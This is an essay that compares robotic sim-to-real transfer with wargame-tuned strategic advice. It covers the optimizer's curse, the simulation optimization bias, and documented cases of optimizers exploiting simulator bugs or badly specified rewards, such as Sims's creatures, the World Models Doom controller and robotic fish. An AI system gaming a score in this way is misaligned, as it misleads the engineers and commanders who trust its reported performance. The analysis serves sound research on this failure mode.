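# Robotic sim-to-real transfer as a model for strategic advice tuned to wargames

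## Simulators, wargames and exercise-tuned advice

Sim-to-real transfer, now common in robotics, means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on the physical robot. Training in simulation is cheap and fast, and falls don't damage the robot. But no simulation matches the physical world exactly, so a robot that walks well in simulation may stumble in reality. Roboticists call this mismatch and the resulting loss of performance the reality gap, and much of their work goes into narrowing it.

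Military staffs have long practised in simulation too. A wargame is an exercise in which opposing sides make decisions in a simulated conflict, while rules, umpires or a program settle the results. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence in wargames as a player, an analyst and a source of plans. A plan that did best in a wargame could then reach a commander as advice about a war, and it may fit the wargame better than the war. Robotics has long dealt with this kind of mismatch. Whether its experience is useful to strategists depends first on what the terms mean in each field.

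### A robot that learns to walk

Engineers teaching a four-legged robot to walk start with a simulator, a model, usually a program, that stands in for the real system and computes what happens after each action. For a walking robot, the simulator is a physics engine that contains the masses and lengths of the limbs, the strength of the motors and the friction of the ground. Many times in each simulated second, it uses the forces at the joints to compute how the body moves and where the feet touch the ground, then outputs the new state.

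The robot's policy, a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, determines what it does in that state. The robot observes its joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt, and its actions are commands to the motors. The policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers or more. Engineers write a reward rather than setting these numbers by hand. The reward scores each step, adding points for forward speed and deducting a few for wasted energy and many for falling over.

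Reinforcement learning connects the two. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, describe it as an agent learning to make decisions by interacting with its environment so as to maximise rewards. The policy tries actions with some randomness mixed in. The algorithm compares the reward that followed with a running estimate of what is normal in that state, and shifts the network's numbers so that better-than-normal actions become more likely. Over millions of steps, usually on many simulated robots at once, flailing gives way to shuffling and then to a gait. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

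$$J_{sim}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{sim}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T],$$

the expected sum of rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps in the simulator. Then the engineers copy the network onto the real robot and switch it on. From that moment only $J_{real}(\pi)$ counts, the same sum in the physical world, and nothing in the training procedure measured it.

### Who settles the result

Adjudication, the step that decides what the players' moves achieve, is the part of a wargame that corresponds to the physics engine. If Blue (by convention one's own side) sends a frigate north and Red (the adversary) fires on it, someone or something has to determine whether the frigate sinks. The choice of adjudicator largely determines how often a staff can repeat the game, which matters because a learning algorithm needs many repetitions.

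In discussion games, players argue for what their moves would accomplish, and a human umpire, such as an experienced officer or regional specialist, judges the result. These games can account for alliance politics, domestic opinion or a bluff. They are nearly impossible to repeat, because players who have been through a scenario know what is coming. They also take many people and a lot of time, even when computers help. The U.S. Air Force's GE 26 Benchmark Wargame, a hybrid in which simulations informed the adjudication, ended on 27 March 2026. It occupied more than 150 participants for two weeks, and *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that they completed just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time.

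Board wargames replace most of the umpire's judgement with fixed rules and tables. For example, an attack at three-to-one odds with a roll of four forces the defender to retreat. One play takes people an afternoon or a weekend. But because the rules are explicit, a programmer can write them as code, and the game then runs as fast as the processor allows.

Computer combat simulations track each unit's position, sensors and weapons and draw random numbers to decide who detects and hits whom. Chance and colleagues report that one of them, Command: Modern Operations, has users across the American services and in the British Ministry of Defence. During training on a rented cloud machine, they ran it at 85 steps a second and a simpler simulator, RET, at 735. In its *RFI* (2025), a request for information from industry, the U.S. Air Force asked for simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real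 time.

The newest kind of adjudicator is a language model, which reads the players' moves in ordinary prose and writes what happens next. Like a human umpire, it can accept a move that no rule-writer foresaw. Two games that Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists as AI-adjudicated probably work this way. One runs on a platform by the firm ExpertTheory, and the other is *The Great Awakening*, which Alastair Kocho-Williams built for research and teaching and which takes 45 to 60 minutes with human players. If language models also play the sides, thousands of repetitions become practical, but each ruling takes far more computing than a step in a combat simulation, and the same move can get different rulings on different runs.

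Combat simulations and board games in code can realistically be played millions of times, games run by a language model thousands of times, and the discussion games in which people take up the broadest questions once or a handful of times. A single exercise may combine several kinds. The Air Force request covers a mode with a person in the loop, for observing how commanders improvise, and a mode in which a person only supervises, for broad exploration. Physics-based tools settle the engagements in both modes.

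### Three routes from a wargame to advice

Exercise-tuned advice is strategic advice from a source that was trained on wargame results or chosen because it did well in wargames. The source can be a neural network, a written plan or a human adviser with a good record in exercises.

The method closest to robotics is to train an algorithm inside a computer simulation. The algorithm plays, receives a reward, adjusts its policy and plays again, and the finished policy recommends moves. A second method chooses among fixed candidates. A staff writes three courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), plays each against a Red team and presents the winning plan, or a ministry buys whichever program scored best. The third method uses logs of games that other people or programs played. A model can learn from these by imitating the winners or by predicting which moves preceded victory, without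 playing a game itself.

Choosing among plans by their wargame scores is optimization, just as training is. Write $J_{game}(a)$ for the average score that a plan or adviser $a$ earns in the wargame. Both methods look for a high $J_{game}$, but training searches all the policies that the network can represent, while a staff with three plans searches only those three. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9, so lengthening the list soon adds little. Training usually reaches higher scores because each result changes the next candidate, and the search can arrive at a plan that nobody would have put on a list. The difference becomes less clear when selection is repeated, since a staff that keeps its two best plans, varies them and plays again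 is running a slow evolutionary algorithm.

### What is in use, and at what level

Soldiers distinguish between the tactical level, where units fight engagements, the operational level of campaigns, and the strategic level, where governments decide what forces to build, which commitments to honour and whether to fight. Most published work on training concerns the tactical level.

Chance and colleagues at the consultancy Frazer-Nash built a tool called Red Force Response for a project of Dstl, the British defence laboratory; their paper dates from 2024 or later. They trained an agent to command Red, so that a Blue planner could see what an enemy might try. In one scenario, Red aircraft had to stop an armoured column before it took two bridges. After 17,587 practice campaigns in RET, the agent won 91% of its test campaigns, compared with 27% for a human user's plan. In the other scenario, Red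 defended a coast in Command: Modern Operations against a Blue side that followed a fixed script, and the best agent won 85% of the time. The reward in that scenario included 100 points for a win plus one point for each of the 10,800 time steps that remained, so an early win could earn up to about a hundred times as many points as a late one.

The agents achieved these win rates in the same simulators they trained in. RET does not model morale, fatigue, maintenance or fuel, and Chance and colleagues intend it to be used alongside a more detailed tool. They also concede that a real Red commander might refuse the risks their agent took. Still, the first application they propose is a desktop program in which a trained policy would advise a planner on likely Red courses of action.

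Simpler games make the dependence on rules easier to see. In *From Rules to Reasoning*, a paper for a 2026 symposium, Straford, Reliford and Milligan trained teams of three drones to play capture-the-flag on a 20-by-15 grid. A hit takes 25 of a drone's 100 health points and earns the attacker 5 points of reward per health point. A kill adds another 50, and hitting a friendly drone deducts 100. The game ignores line of sight, so a drone can shoot through an obstacle. Straford and colleagues have so far only proposed later agents that would form and test their own strategies.

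The clearest example at the strategic level is *MiniHedgemony*, a 2025 Stanford course project by Wang and Soatto. It is a two-player, 20-turn simplification of Hedgemony, a RAND Corporation game that helps defence planners think about dividing limited resources among forces, readiness and modernization. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent. It then played frozen earlier versions of the other side, so that it would not overfit to a single rival. When the reward matched the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations. Wang and Soatto hoped that penalizing losses or actions would produce more careful strategists, but both sides became passive and let the turns run out. The project is small and does not claim to reproduce RAND's full game, but it shows how easily a change in the scoring can change the strategy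 that training finds.

Government programmes are more ambitious than the published experiments, but they are mostly still plans. The January 2026 strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, includes two such projects: Ender's Foundry, for AI-enabled simulation, and Agent Network, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Air Force request of November 2025 covered reinforcement-learning adversaries and also the second route, selection. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025), officials wanted software to rank courses of action and show commanders outcomes drawn from "millions of possible branches". At that scale, selection is no longer clearly the weak form of optimization. In April 2026, however, the Air Force added a notice that it did not intend to ask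 for bids at that time. Its WarMatrix system did make its operational debut, at GE 26, in what Stassis (2026) describes in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* as human-machine teaming, with judgement left to people.

Military interest has continued. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, as planning to apply the tools that explore Blue's courses of action to Red's as well. The Army tried COA-GPT, a planning assistant that generates and compares options, at an exercise in July 2026. Such comparison counts as exercise-tuning only if the scores come from a simulated fight. The Marine Corps has scheduled a tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 in which people play the professional edition of Command against an AI made by the company Strategy Robot. *Military service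 members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the AI relies on computational game theory, but not how the company trained it.

The same tournament includes a modest example of the third route. Harper writes that players will get a language model that uses the game data to identify their weaknesses and suggest better decisions. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on a far larger archive of more than 400,000 recorded battles from MiaoSuan, a Chinese platform on which tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI agents have competed. It uses the records to create about 1,200 test questions on reading a situation, judging an opponent and choosing a policy. It does not use them for training, though an archive of that size would suit training well. GE 26 also left a dataset for later study, but it is built from only a handful of moves.

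Tests of this kind can tune advice without any training if a buyer picks an adviser by its score. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded nine language models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Their rubric covers target selection, resource allocation, timing and preserving one's own force. WARBENCH is not a wargame in the sense used here, because nobody plays the scenarios out. Li and colleagues also cut large wars down to local engagements to keep the questions tactical. They warn that optimizing for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the old fallacies of attrition warfare.

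### The proposed comparison

The comparison with robotics pairs the parts as follows.

| In robotics | In strategy |
|---|---|
| Simulator, such as a physics engine | Wargame, including its adjudication |
| Policy | Advice, or the adviser that produces it |
| Reward | Score or victory condition in the wargame |
| Hardware | Actual conflict |
| Domain randomization: training across many versions of the simulator with randomly drawn parameters | Testing or training advice across many variants of a wargame |
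| System identification: estimating the simulator's parameters or equations from real measurements | Fitting combat models to the history of past wars |
| Real-world fine-tuning: further training on data from the hardware | Correcting advice with evidence from outside the wargame |

The upper four rows assign roles. The lower three pair roboticists' remedies with counterparts that a defence staff might try. This raises the question of whether advice with a high $J_{game}$ falls short in war for the same reasons that a policy with a high $J_{sim}$ falls short on hardware. It also raises the question of whether the remedies still work when applied to strategic advice.

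## How an optimizer exploits errors in a simulator

Any search that keeps whatever scores best in a simulator will tend to keep candidates that the simulator overrates, even when the simulator is right on average. Each score is the candidate's true performance plus the simulator's error, so choosing the highest scores tends to favor candidates with positive errors. This holds for selecting among existing candidates as well as for training new ones.

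### Why the winner disappoints

Write a plan's score in the simulator as

$$S = V + E,$$

where $V$ is the plan's real value and $E$ is the simulator's error about that plan. A high score can come from a high $V$ or a high $E$, and a search that sees only $S$ has no way of telling which. Keeping the highest $S$ therefore favours both.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 plans. Their real values follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the wargame adds an independent error to each, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. For a plan picked in advance, the score is a fair estimate. For the winner it isn't. The variance of the scores is $5^2 + 10^2 = 125$, which gives a standard deviation of about 11.2. The best of a thousand lies about 3.2 of these above the mean, so the winner scores about 86. How much of that is real follows from the standard formula for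 two normal quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = 50 + \frac{25}{125}\,(S - 50).$$

Only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from real differences between plans, so on average only a fifth of the winner's 36-point lead is real, and the winner's true value is about 57. The same calculation gives these averages for shorter and longer lists.

| Plans tried | Winner's score | Winner's real value | Overstatement |
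|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.2 | 53.4 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 57.2 | 29.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 104.4 | 60.9 | 43.5 |

Going from ten plans to a million adds 37 points to the chosen plan's score but only seven to eight to its real value. With a thousand plans, choosing by score gets the staff a plan really worth 57, which is still better than the 50 they would average by choosing at random. But the best of the thousand is really worth about 66, and the staff will probably miss it.

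Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts had not properly appreciated it. In their smallest example, an analyst estimates the values of three alternatives, each with a true value of zero, with a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst is disappointed by that amount on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a clearly better alternative tends to get the highest estimate even without a favorable error. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some figures affected by an error in their simulation model, and the pattern still held.

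Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the example above, that means reporting 57 instead of 86. The adjustment requires the spread of the real values, which the analyst doesn't know. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that both the 2006 paper and one that the blogger co-wrote a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such spreads from the data. If every plan's score is equally noisy, the adjustment gives the winner a more realistic score without changing the ranking. That score matters when a commander compares the winner with an option that was never tested in the game, such as doing nothing. If some plans' scores are much noisier than others, the ranking can change too.

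### Bad luck and repeatable flaws

The source of the errors matters, and the example didn't specify it. Suppose they come from dice. The staff played each plan through the wargame once, and the winner's frigates happened to survive. The staff can then replay each plan 100 times and average the results, which cuts the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 1. The winner now scores about 66.5, and its true value is about 65.9. This almost removes the curse but takes 100 times as many games.

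Replaying a wargame and averaging the results reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that occurs in every play. If the rules let tanks drive without fuel, a plan in which tanks outrun their supply trucks will do well on the first play and on the hundredth.

Such flaws can be rare and still dominate a search. Say that one plan in 1,000 relies on a flaw that gives it a score of 100 although it is really worth 20, and that the staff has averaged away the dice, so that no honest plan comes near 100. A search wins with the flawed plan whenever it meets one. With $n$ plans drawn at random, the probability of that is

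$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The staff with ten plans gets a winner worth about 57 on average, hardly less than it would without the flaw. The staff with a thousand plans gets about 37, since it ends up with the flawed plan more often than not. With ten thousand plans the average is practically 20. More searching improved the real result, slowly, when the errors were independent and bell-shaped. Here it makes the real result worse.

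Simulation exploitation means scoring well in a simulator by relying on an error that the real system does not share. The optimizer does this without intent, by selecting the plan with the highest score even when that score depends on the error.

A learning algorithm doesn't draw its candidates at random, so the percentages above don't apply directly. If exploiting the flaw a little raises the reward a little, each update pushes the policy to exploit it more, and training finds the flaw far sooner than random draws would. Training may never find a flaw that raises the reward only after a long, exact sequence of actions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that a reinforcement learning algorithm will inevitably discover the tiniest inaccuracies in a simulator. That is too strong as a general law, but it is a sensible assumption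 for a long training run.

People who build simulators from data usually judge them by their average accuracy in predicting the next state. A simulator can pass that test and still contain one wrong transition that a policy can exploit to get a high score. The same paper therefore treats building the simulator as a game against a policy player, which looks for the behaviour whose simulated value differs most from its real value.

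### The simulation optimization bias

Nobody knows the exact friction or mass of a real robot, so engineers may draw these values at random for each simulator, a method called domain randomization. A policy trained this way is subject to a version of the optimizer's curse, because it can score well partly through luck in which simulators were drawn. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) examine how much the score overstates the policy's performance.

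Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's parameters and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers in the policy, and let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\theta$ in simulator $\xi$. What the engineers want is a policy that does well on average over all the plausible simulators:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\theta, \xi)].$$

They can't run infinitely many simulators, so they draw $n$ of them and maximize the average over those:

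$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i).$$

The simulation optimization bias is the expected amount by which the best score found in the sampled simulators exceeds the best score truly attainable:

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta).$$

It can't be negative, and the argument is short. Call the truly best policy $\theta^*$. In any particular sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of $\theta^*$, because $\theta^*$ is one of the candidates. So

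$$\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta) \ge \hat{J}_n(\theta^*).$$

Now average both sides over all the samples that the engineers might have drawn. The right-hand side becomes $J(\theta^*)$, since for a fixed policy the sample average is right on average. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \ge J(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} J(\theta),$$

and therefore $b \ge 0$. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which in this setting says that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The bias is zero only if $\theta^*$ comes out on top in practically every sample.

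The bias also shrinks or stays the same as $n$ increases, because a policy scored on more simulators has less room to fit the quirks of any one. If we leave out each of $n+1$ simulators in turn, we get $n+1$ groups of $n$. A policy's average score over all $n+1$ simulators equals the mean of its average scores over these groups. A single policy used for every group can't beat the best policies chosen separately for each group. The expected best score on $n+1$ simulators is therefore no higher than on $n$.

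Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult. A person sits in it, on either Mars or Venus, about to go straight up, and would like to go up as little as possible. The only control is the extension $\theta$ of the spring. By conservation of energy the height is

$$h = \frac{k(\theta - x)^2}{2mg},$$

where $m$ is the mass (1 kg, so a small person), $g$ the planet's gravity, $k$ the stiffness of the spring and $x$ the extension at which it exerts no force. On Mars $g$ is 3.71, $k$ is 1,000 and $x$ is half a metre. On Venus they are 8.87, 3,000 and one and a half metres. The planet is Venus with probability 0.7. No setting is safe on both, and the best compromise, about 1.25 m, gives an average height of roughly 30.1 m.

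If the optimizer plans from one simulated trip, and that trip is on Venus, it sets the spring to exactly 1.5 m and predicts a height of zero. If the catapult is really on Mars, the passenger goes up about 135 m. A single simulation always allows a predicted height of zero, whichever planet it shows, so the bias at $n = 1$ is the full 30.1 m. With two simulations, the bias falls to about 14 m because some samples contain both planets. With 30, Muratore and colleagues report a bias of about 0.911 m.

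The passenger's average disappointment is larger than the bias. The bias compares the predicted score with the best attainable one, and the policy that won on the sample is usually a little worse than the best attainable one. In the catapult with 30 simulations this second loss comes to roughly another 0.9 m. (Muratore and colleagues call a policy's shortfall from the best attainable score its optimality gap, and their training method SPOTA stops when an estimated upper limit on the gap is small enough.)

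All this depends on the passenger landing on Mars or Venus in the stated proportions, and on the simulations being drawn from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee this when the target is a real system. If the catapult is on Jupiter, or if there is wind and none of the simulations contains it, then drawing more simulations pushes the bias towards zero while the answer stays wrong. The same can happen with the plan that scores 100 and is worth 20. If every version of the wargame omits fuel, the plan scores 100 in all of them, and a staff could measure a bias of almost zero and still recommend the plan. The formula measures the error that comes from which simulators happened to be sampled, but not an error that they all share.

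### Free energy in physics engines

The best-known cases involve shared errors. In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred virtual creatures made of blocks. A program simulated each creature, measured how fast it swam or how high it jumped, kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with mutated and recombined copies of those. A run of 300 creatures over 100 generations meant up to 30,000 trials, enough to make hitting a one-in-a-thousand flaw nearly certain if the draws were random. Sims's page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a reel of "bloopers" in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

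*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of optimizers exploiting simulator errors, including one from Sims. He at first computed his creatures' motion by Euler's method, which moves each body in a straight line at its current velocity for one small time step and then updates the velocity. This was accurate enough for typical motion but not for fast motion, so some creatures reached impossible speeds in the water by twitching small body parts.

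An undamped spring shows why speed matters here. If it oscillates at angular frequency $\omega$ and the time step is $\Delta t$, Euler's method multiplies its energy at each step by

$$1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2,$$

where real physics would leave the energy unchanged. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a spring that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step. At ten swings a second it gains about 39%. A creature that twitches fast enough is collecting energy from the rounding. The published version of Sims's system uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step.

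His collision code had a second bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the program threw the creature into the air, and creatures bred for jumping came to rely on this.

Two decades later, Nick Cheney and his collaborators evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that varied its time step to save computing time. It took smaller steps for creatures with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and larger steps for creatures with few. Evolution exploited this shortcut by reducing the bodies to a handful of cells. At the resulting large steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed them out, which added energy that made the creatures vibrate across the floor. Cheney's group had to raise the minimum body size, add damping on contact with the ground and change the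 rule for the time step.

Lehman and colleagues also describe software that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Part of the goal was to keep stress on the aircraft and pilot low. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They commanded forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. In the video game NERO, evolving robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine.

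These stories are good evidence that optimizers exploit simulator errors, but poor evidence of how often, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. Most of the creatures were also never built. We know from physics, rather than from a failed test, that a creature can't get free energy from real water.

Some newer cases include hardware. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a small walking robot, reports that in early experiments a policy settled on a behaviour that earned high reward in simulation but that the developers could not reproduce on the physical robot. They suspect imperfect modelling of motion or contact.

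Simulator errors can also lower a policy's score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested more than ten robot-control models on simulated household tasks and found many episodes in which the robot placed an object correctly and the simulator then flung it away. In one of them, the physics engine PhysX registered a can as inside the wall of a basket, although the two had not overlapped one step earlier. Within a single step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it. The benchmarks count such episodes as policy failures, so the test results understate how well the policy performs. In training, errors also change the policy's behaviour, because the algorithm steers it away from motions that trigger score-lowering errors and towards motions that trigger score-raising ones. Even if a simulator's errors raise and lower scores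 equally across all possible behaviour, they can strongly favour the policy in the behaviour that remains after training.

### An agent inside a learned simulator

Engineers wrote the physics engines above by hand, but they can also train a simulator on recordings. The clearest measurements of exploitation come from an experiment with a learned simulator. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

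Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of a player acting at random. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current numbers and the player's action. Together, the two networks formed a playable imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the imitation, and let it play the real game afterward.

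In early trials the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move so that it fizzled out. The real game has no such moves, but the predicting network only approximated the game's rules. The controller could find the network's errors more easily because its inputs included the network's internal memory. A human player would need to read the game engine's internal state to have the same advantage.

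The second network assigns probabilities to possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the simulation picks among them. At low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one, while at high temperature fireballs move erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each 100 times in the real game. The first two score columns show their results, with the spread after the ± sign, and the last column shows the difference.

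| Temperature in training | Simulated score | Real score | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

A player acting at random scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better than random play. Of the five controllers, the one with the highest simulated score did worst in the real game.

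In the top row, though, the controller doesn't have to find a weakness in the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters don't shoot, no matter what the player does, because throwing a fireball is never the most likely next event. Almost any behaviour scores 2,100, so selection has no differences in score to act on. The fizzling fireballs are exploitation in the full sense, because the controller had to move in a particular way to produce them. Both cases give a high score that carries no information about the real game, but a designer would look for the fault in different places.

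More randomness helped up to a point, because an exploit that depends on an exact response from the simulator stops working when the response varies. Beyond that point, the simulated game became too hard to learn much from. At 1.15, the controller scored higher in reality than in training, so a training score can underestimate real performance as well as overestimate it. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting because they could test each controller 100 times in the real game.

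### Two cases from 2026

Learned simulators have improved a great deal since 2018, but optimizers still exploit their errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined learned simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In a pilot, its researchers rebuilt such simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately but were useless for training. According to the single-network simulators, policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when run in physics, outside the learned simulators.

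The recordings explain most of this. The robot never falls in them, so the part of the network that should predict a fall had no example to learn from. Even when the researchers supplied the true history of a robot about to fall, these simulators predicted the fall in only 0 to 12% of cases. Training also led the policies to simulated states and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working policy. Good accuracy on held-out recordings of walking didn't reveal these problems, because the robot doesn't fall in those either.

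In the other case the simulator has a hand-written formula with something missing. Maloney and Ramchandani's group at ETH Zurich trained a soft robotic fish that swims with one motor and a flexible tail. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, chose a cheap fluid model with no memory, in which the force on the tail depends only on its velocity at that instant. For a stroke of amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, the model gives

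$$v = A \cdot 2\pi f, \qquad F_{thrust} \propto v^2.$$

A stroke of 20 degrees once a second and a flutter of 2 degrees ten times a second have the same $v$, so they produce the same thrust in the simulator. In real water, a fish gets much of its thrust from the vortices that a broad stroke sheds. The formula omits these vortices, and no choice of coefficients can correct for that.

A policy with direct control of the motor settled on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't stop it, because the policy made the strokes smaller and faster and reached the same $v$. The group had measured the fluid's coefficients from tail motion in which 92% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 hertz. For the unconstrained policy, only 44% was below 4 hertz, so more than half of its motion was in a range where nobody had compared the simulator with water.

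Maloney and colleagues then capped the frequency that the policy could command, and the constrained policy swam in a real pool, reaching 11 of 22 fixed targets to within 5 cm. They never tested the unconstrained policy on the fish, and they say that its failure there is only an expectation. They did observe the step before such a failure, when training moves a policy out of the region where the simulator has been checked and into one where it gives high rewards.

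### A bad reward in an accurate simulator

Some evolved creatures score well in unintended ways without exploiting any error in the simulator. When Sims first rewarded average speed over the ground, he hoped for walking but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault at the end for extra distance. A real tower also picks up speed as it falls, so the creatures would have scored well even if Sims had built and timed them. The problem was that the reward didn't express what he wanted.

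In the notation of the previous section, simulation exploitation means that $J_{sim}(\pi)$ is high and $J_{real}(\pi)$ is low. With a badly written reward, both can be high even though the policy doesn't do what the reward's designers wanted. A better simulator fixes only the first problem, and fixing the reward can take several attempts. Peter Krcah, who also bred jumping creatures, first rewarded the greatest height reached by the centre of gravity, and some runs produced tall, motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked off the ground and toppled head first, swinging its foot high into the air.

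Simulation exploitation differs from a badly specified goal in that the same behaviour would not earn the same score on the real system. This test can classify cases differently from the way people usually do. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and award huge numbers of points, raising the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game is the real system here, so the points are real and this is not simulation exploitation. In another case, William Punch and some physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. Lehman and colleagues list this among badly specified goals, but low energy was what the physicists wanted. The error was in their energy model, which did not reflect the fact that carbon atoms can't share a point in space, so this is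 simulation exploitation in the sense used here.

Both faults can occur in one wargame. The reward that Chance and colleagues used in Command: Modern Operations strongly favoured early wins, so a reckless rush might maximize it even if the combat model were perfect. A plan that works only because RET leaves out fuel would instead exploit the simulator. An officer reading the recommendation sees an overconfident attack in either case, and needs to know both how the game keeps score and how it models combat to identify the cause.

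A search can also fit its test conditions too closely even without a simulator or a bad reward. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a physical chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip.

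## Why robot policies fail on hardware, and how the gap is measured

A policy can fail on hardware without having exploited a flaw in the simulator. Suppose engineers train a walking robot on a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and it learns a sensible gait. The real floor is polished and has a coefficient of 0.4, so the robot slips and falls. It would also have slipped with a gait written by hand for the simulated floor. Searching less hard for a high score would help against exploitation but wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

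Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the two things that roboticists mean by the gap. One is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The other, which they call the performance gap, belongs to a particular policy:

$$|J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)|.$$

A walking robot with a cautious enough gait can move from simulation to hardware without losing performance, even if the real floor is very different from the simulated one, but a drone that flies at the limit of its motors can fail because of a small difference. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of real physics is neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer.

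### Where simulators and robots differ

Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a fingertip can switch between sticking and slipping. To run quickly, simulators approximate contact with single points, simplified friction laws, or springs and dampers. A policy that learned to grasp in such a simulator may squeeze a real cup too lightly and drop it.

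*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the opposite problem. In the physics engine MuJoCo, objects gradually slip out of a grip because of how it models contact. The researchers therefore attached an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touched it. This removed the false slipping but also hid real failures caused by a weak grip.

Motors cause trouble because most simulators assume they deliver exactly the commanded torque, instantly. Real motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware often filters commands in ways that engineers can't inspect. A motor's torque also depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load. When a robot jumps across a ditch, it accelerates its joints hard, which lowers the voltage and can make the robot land short. Delays also cause failures, because a command that arrives late can correct a tilt the robot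 no longer has.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes a sensing gap in navigation tests on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The simulator gave the agent its exact position. The real robot's wheel and motion sensors gave positions that were off by about 40 cm, but a trip succeeded only if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. Even a policy that steered perfectly by those readings would often have stopped in the wrong place. The researchers replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 cm.

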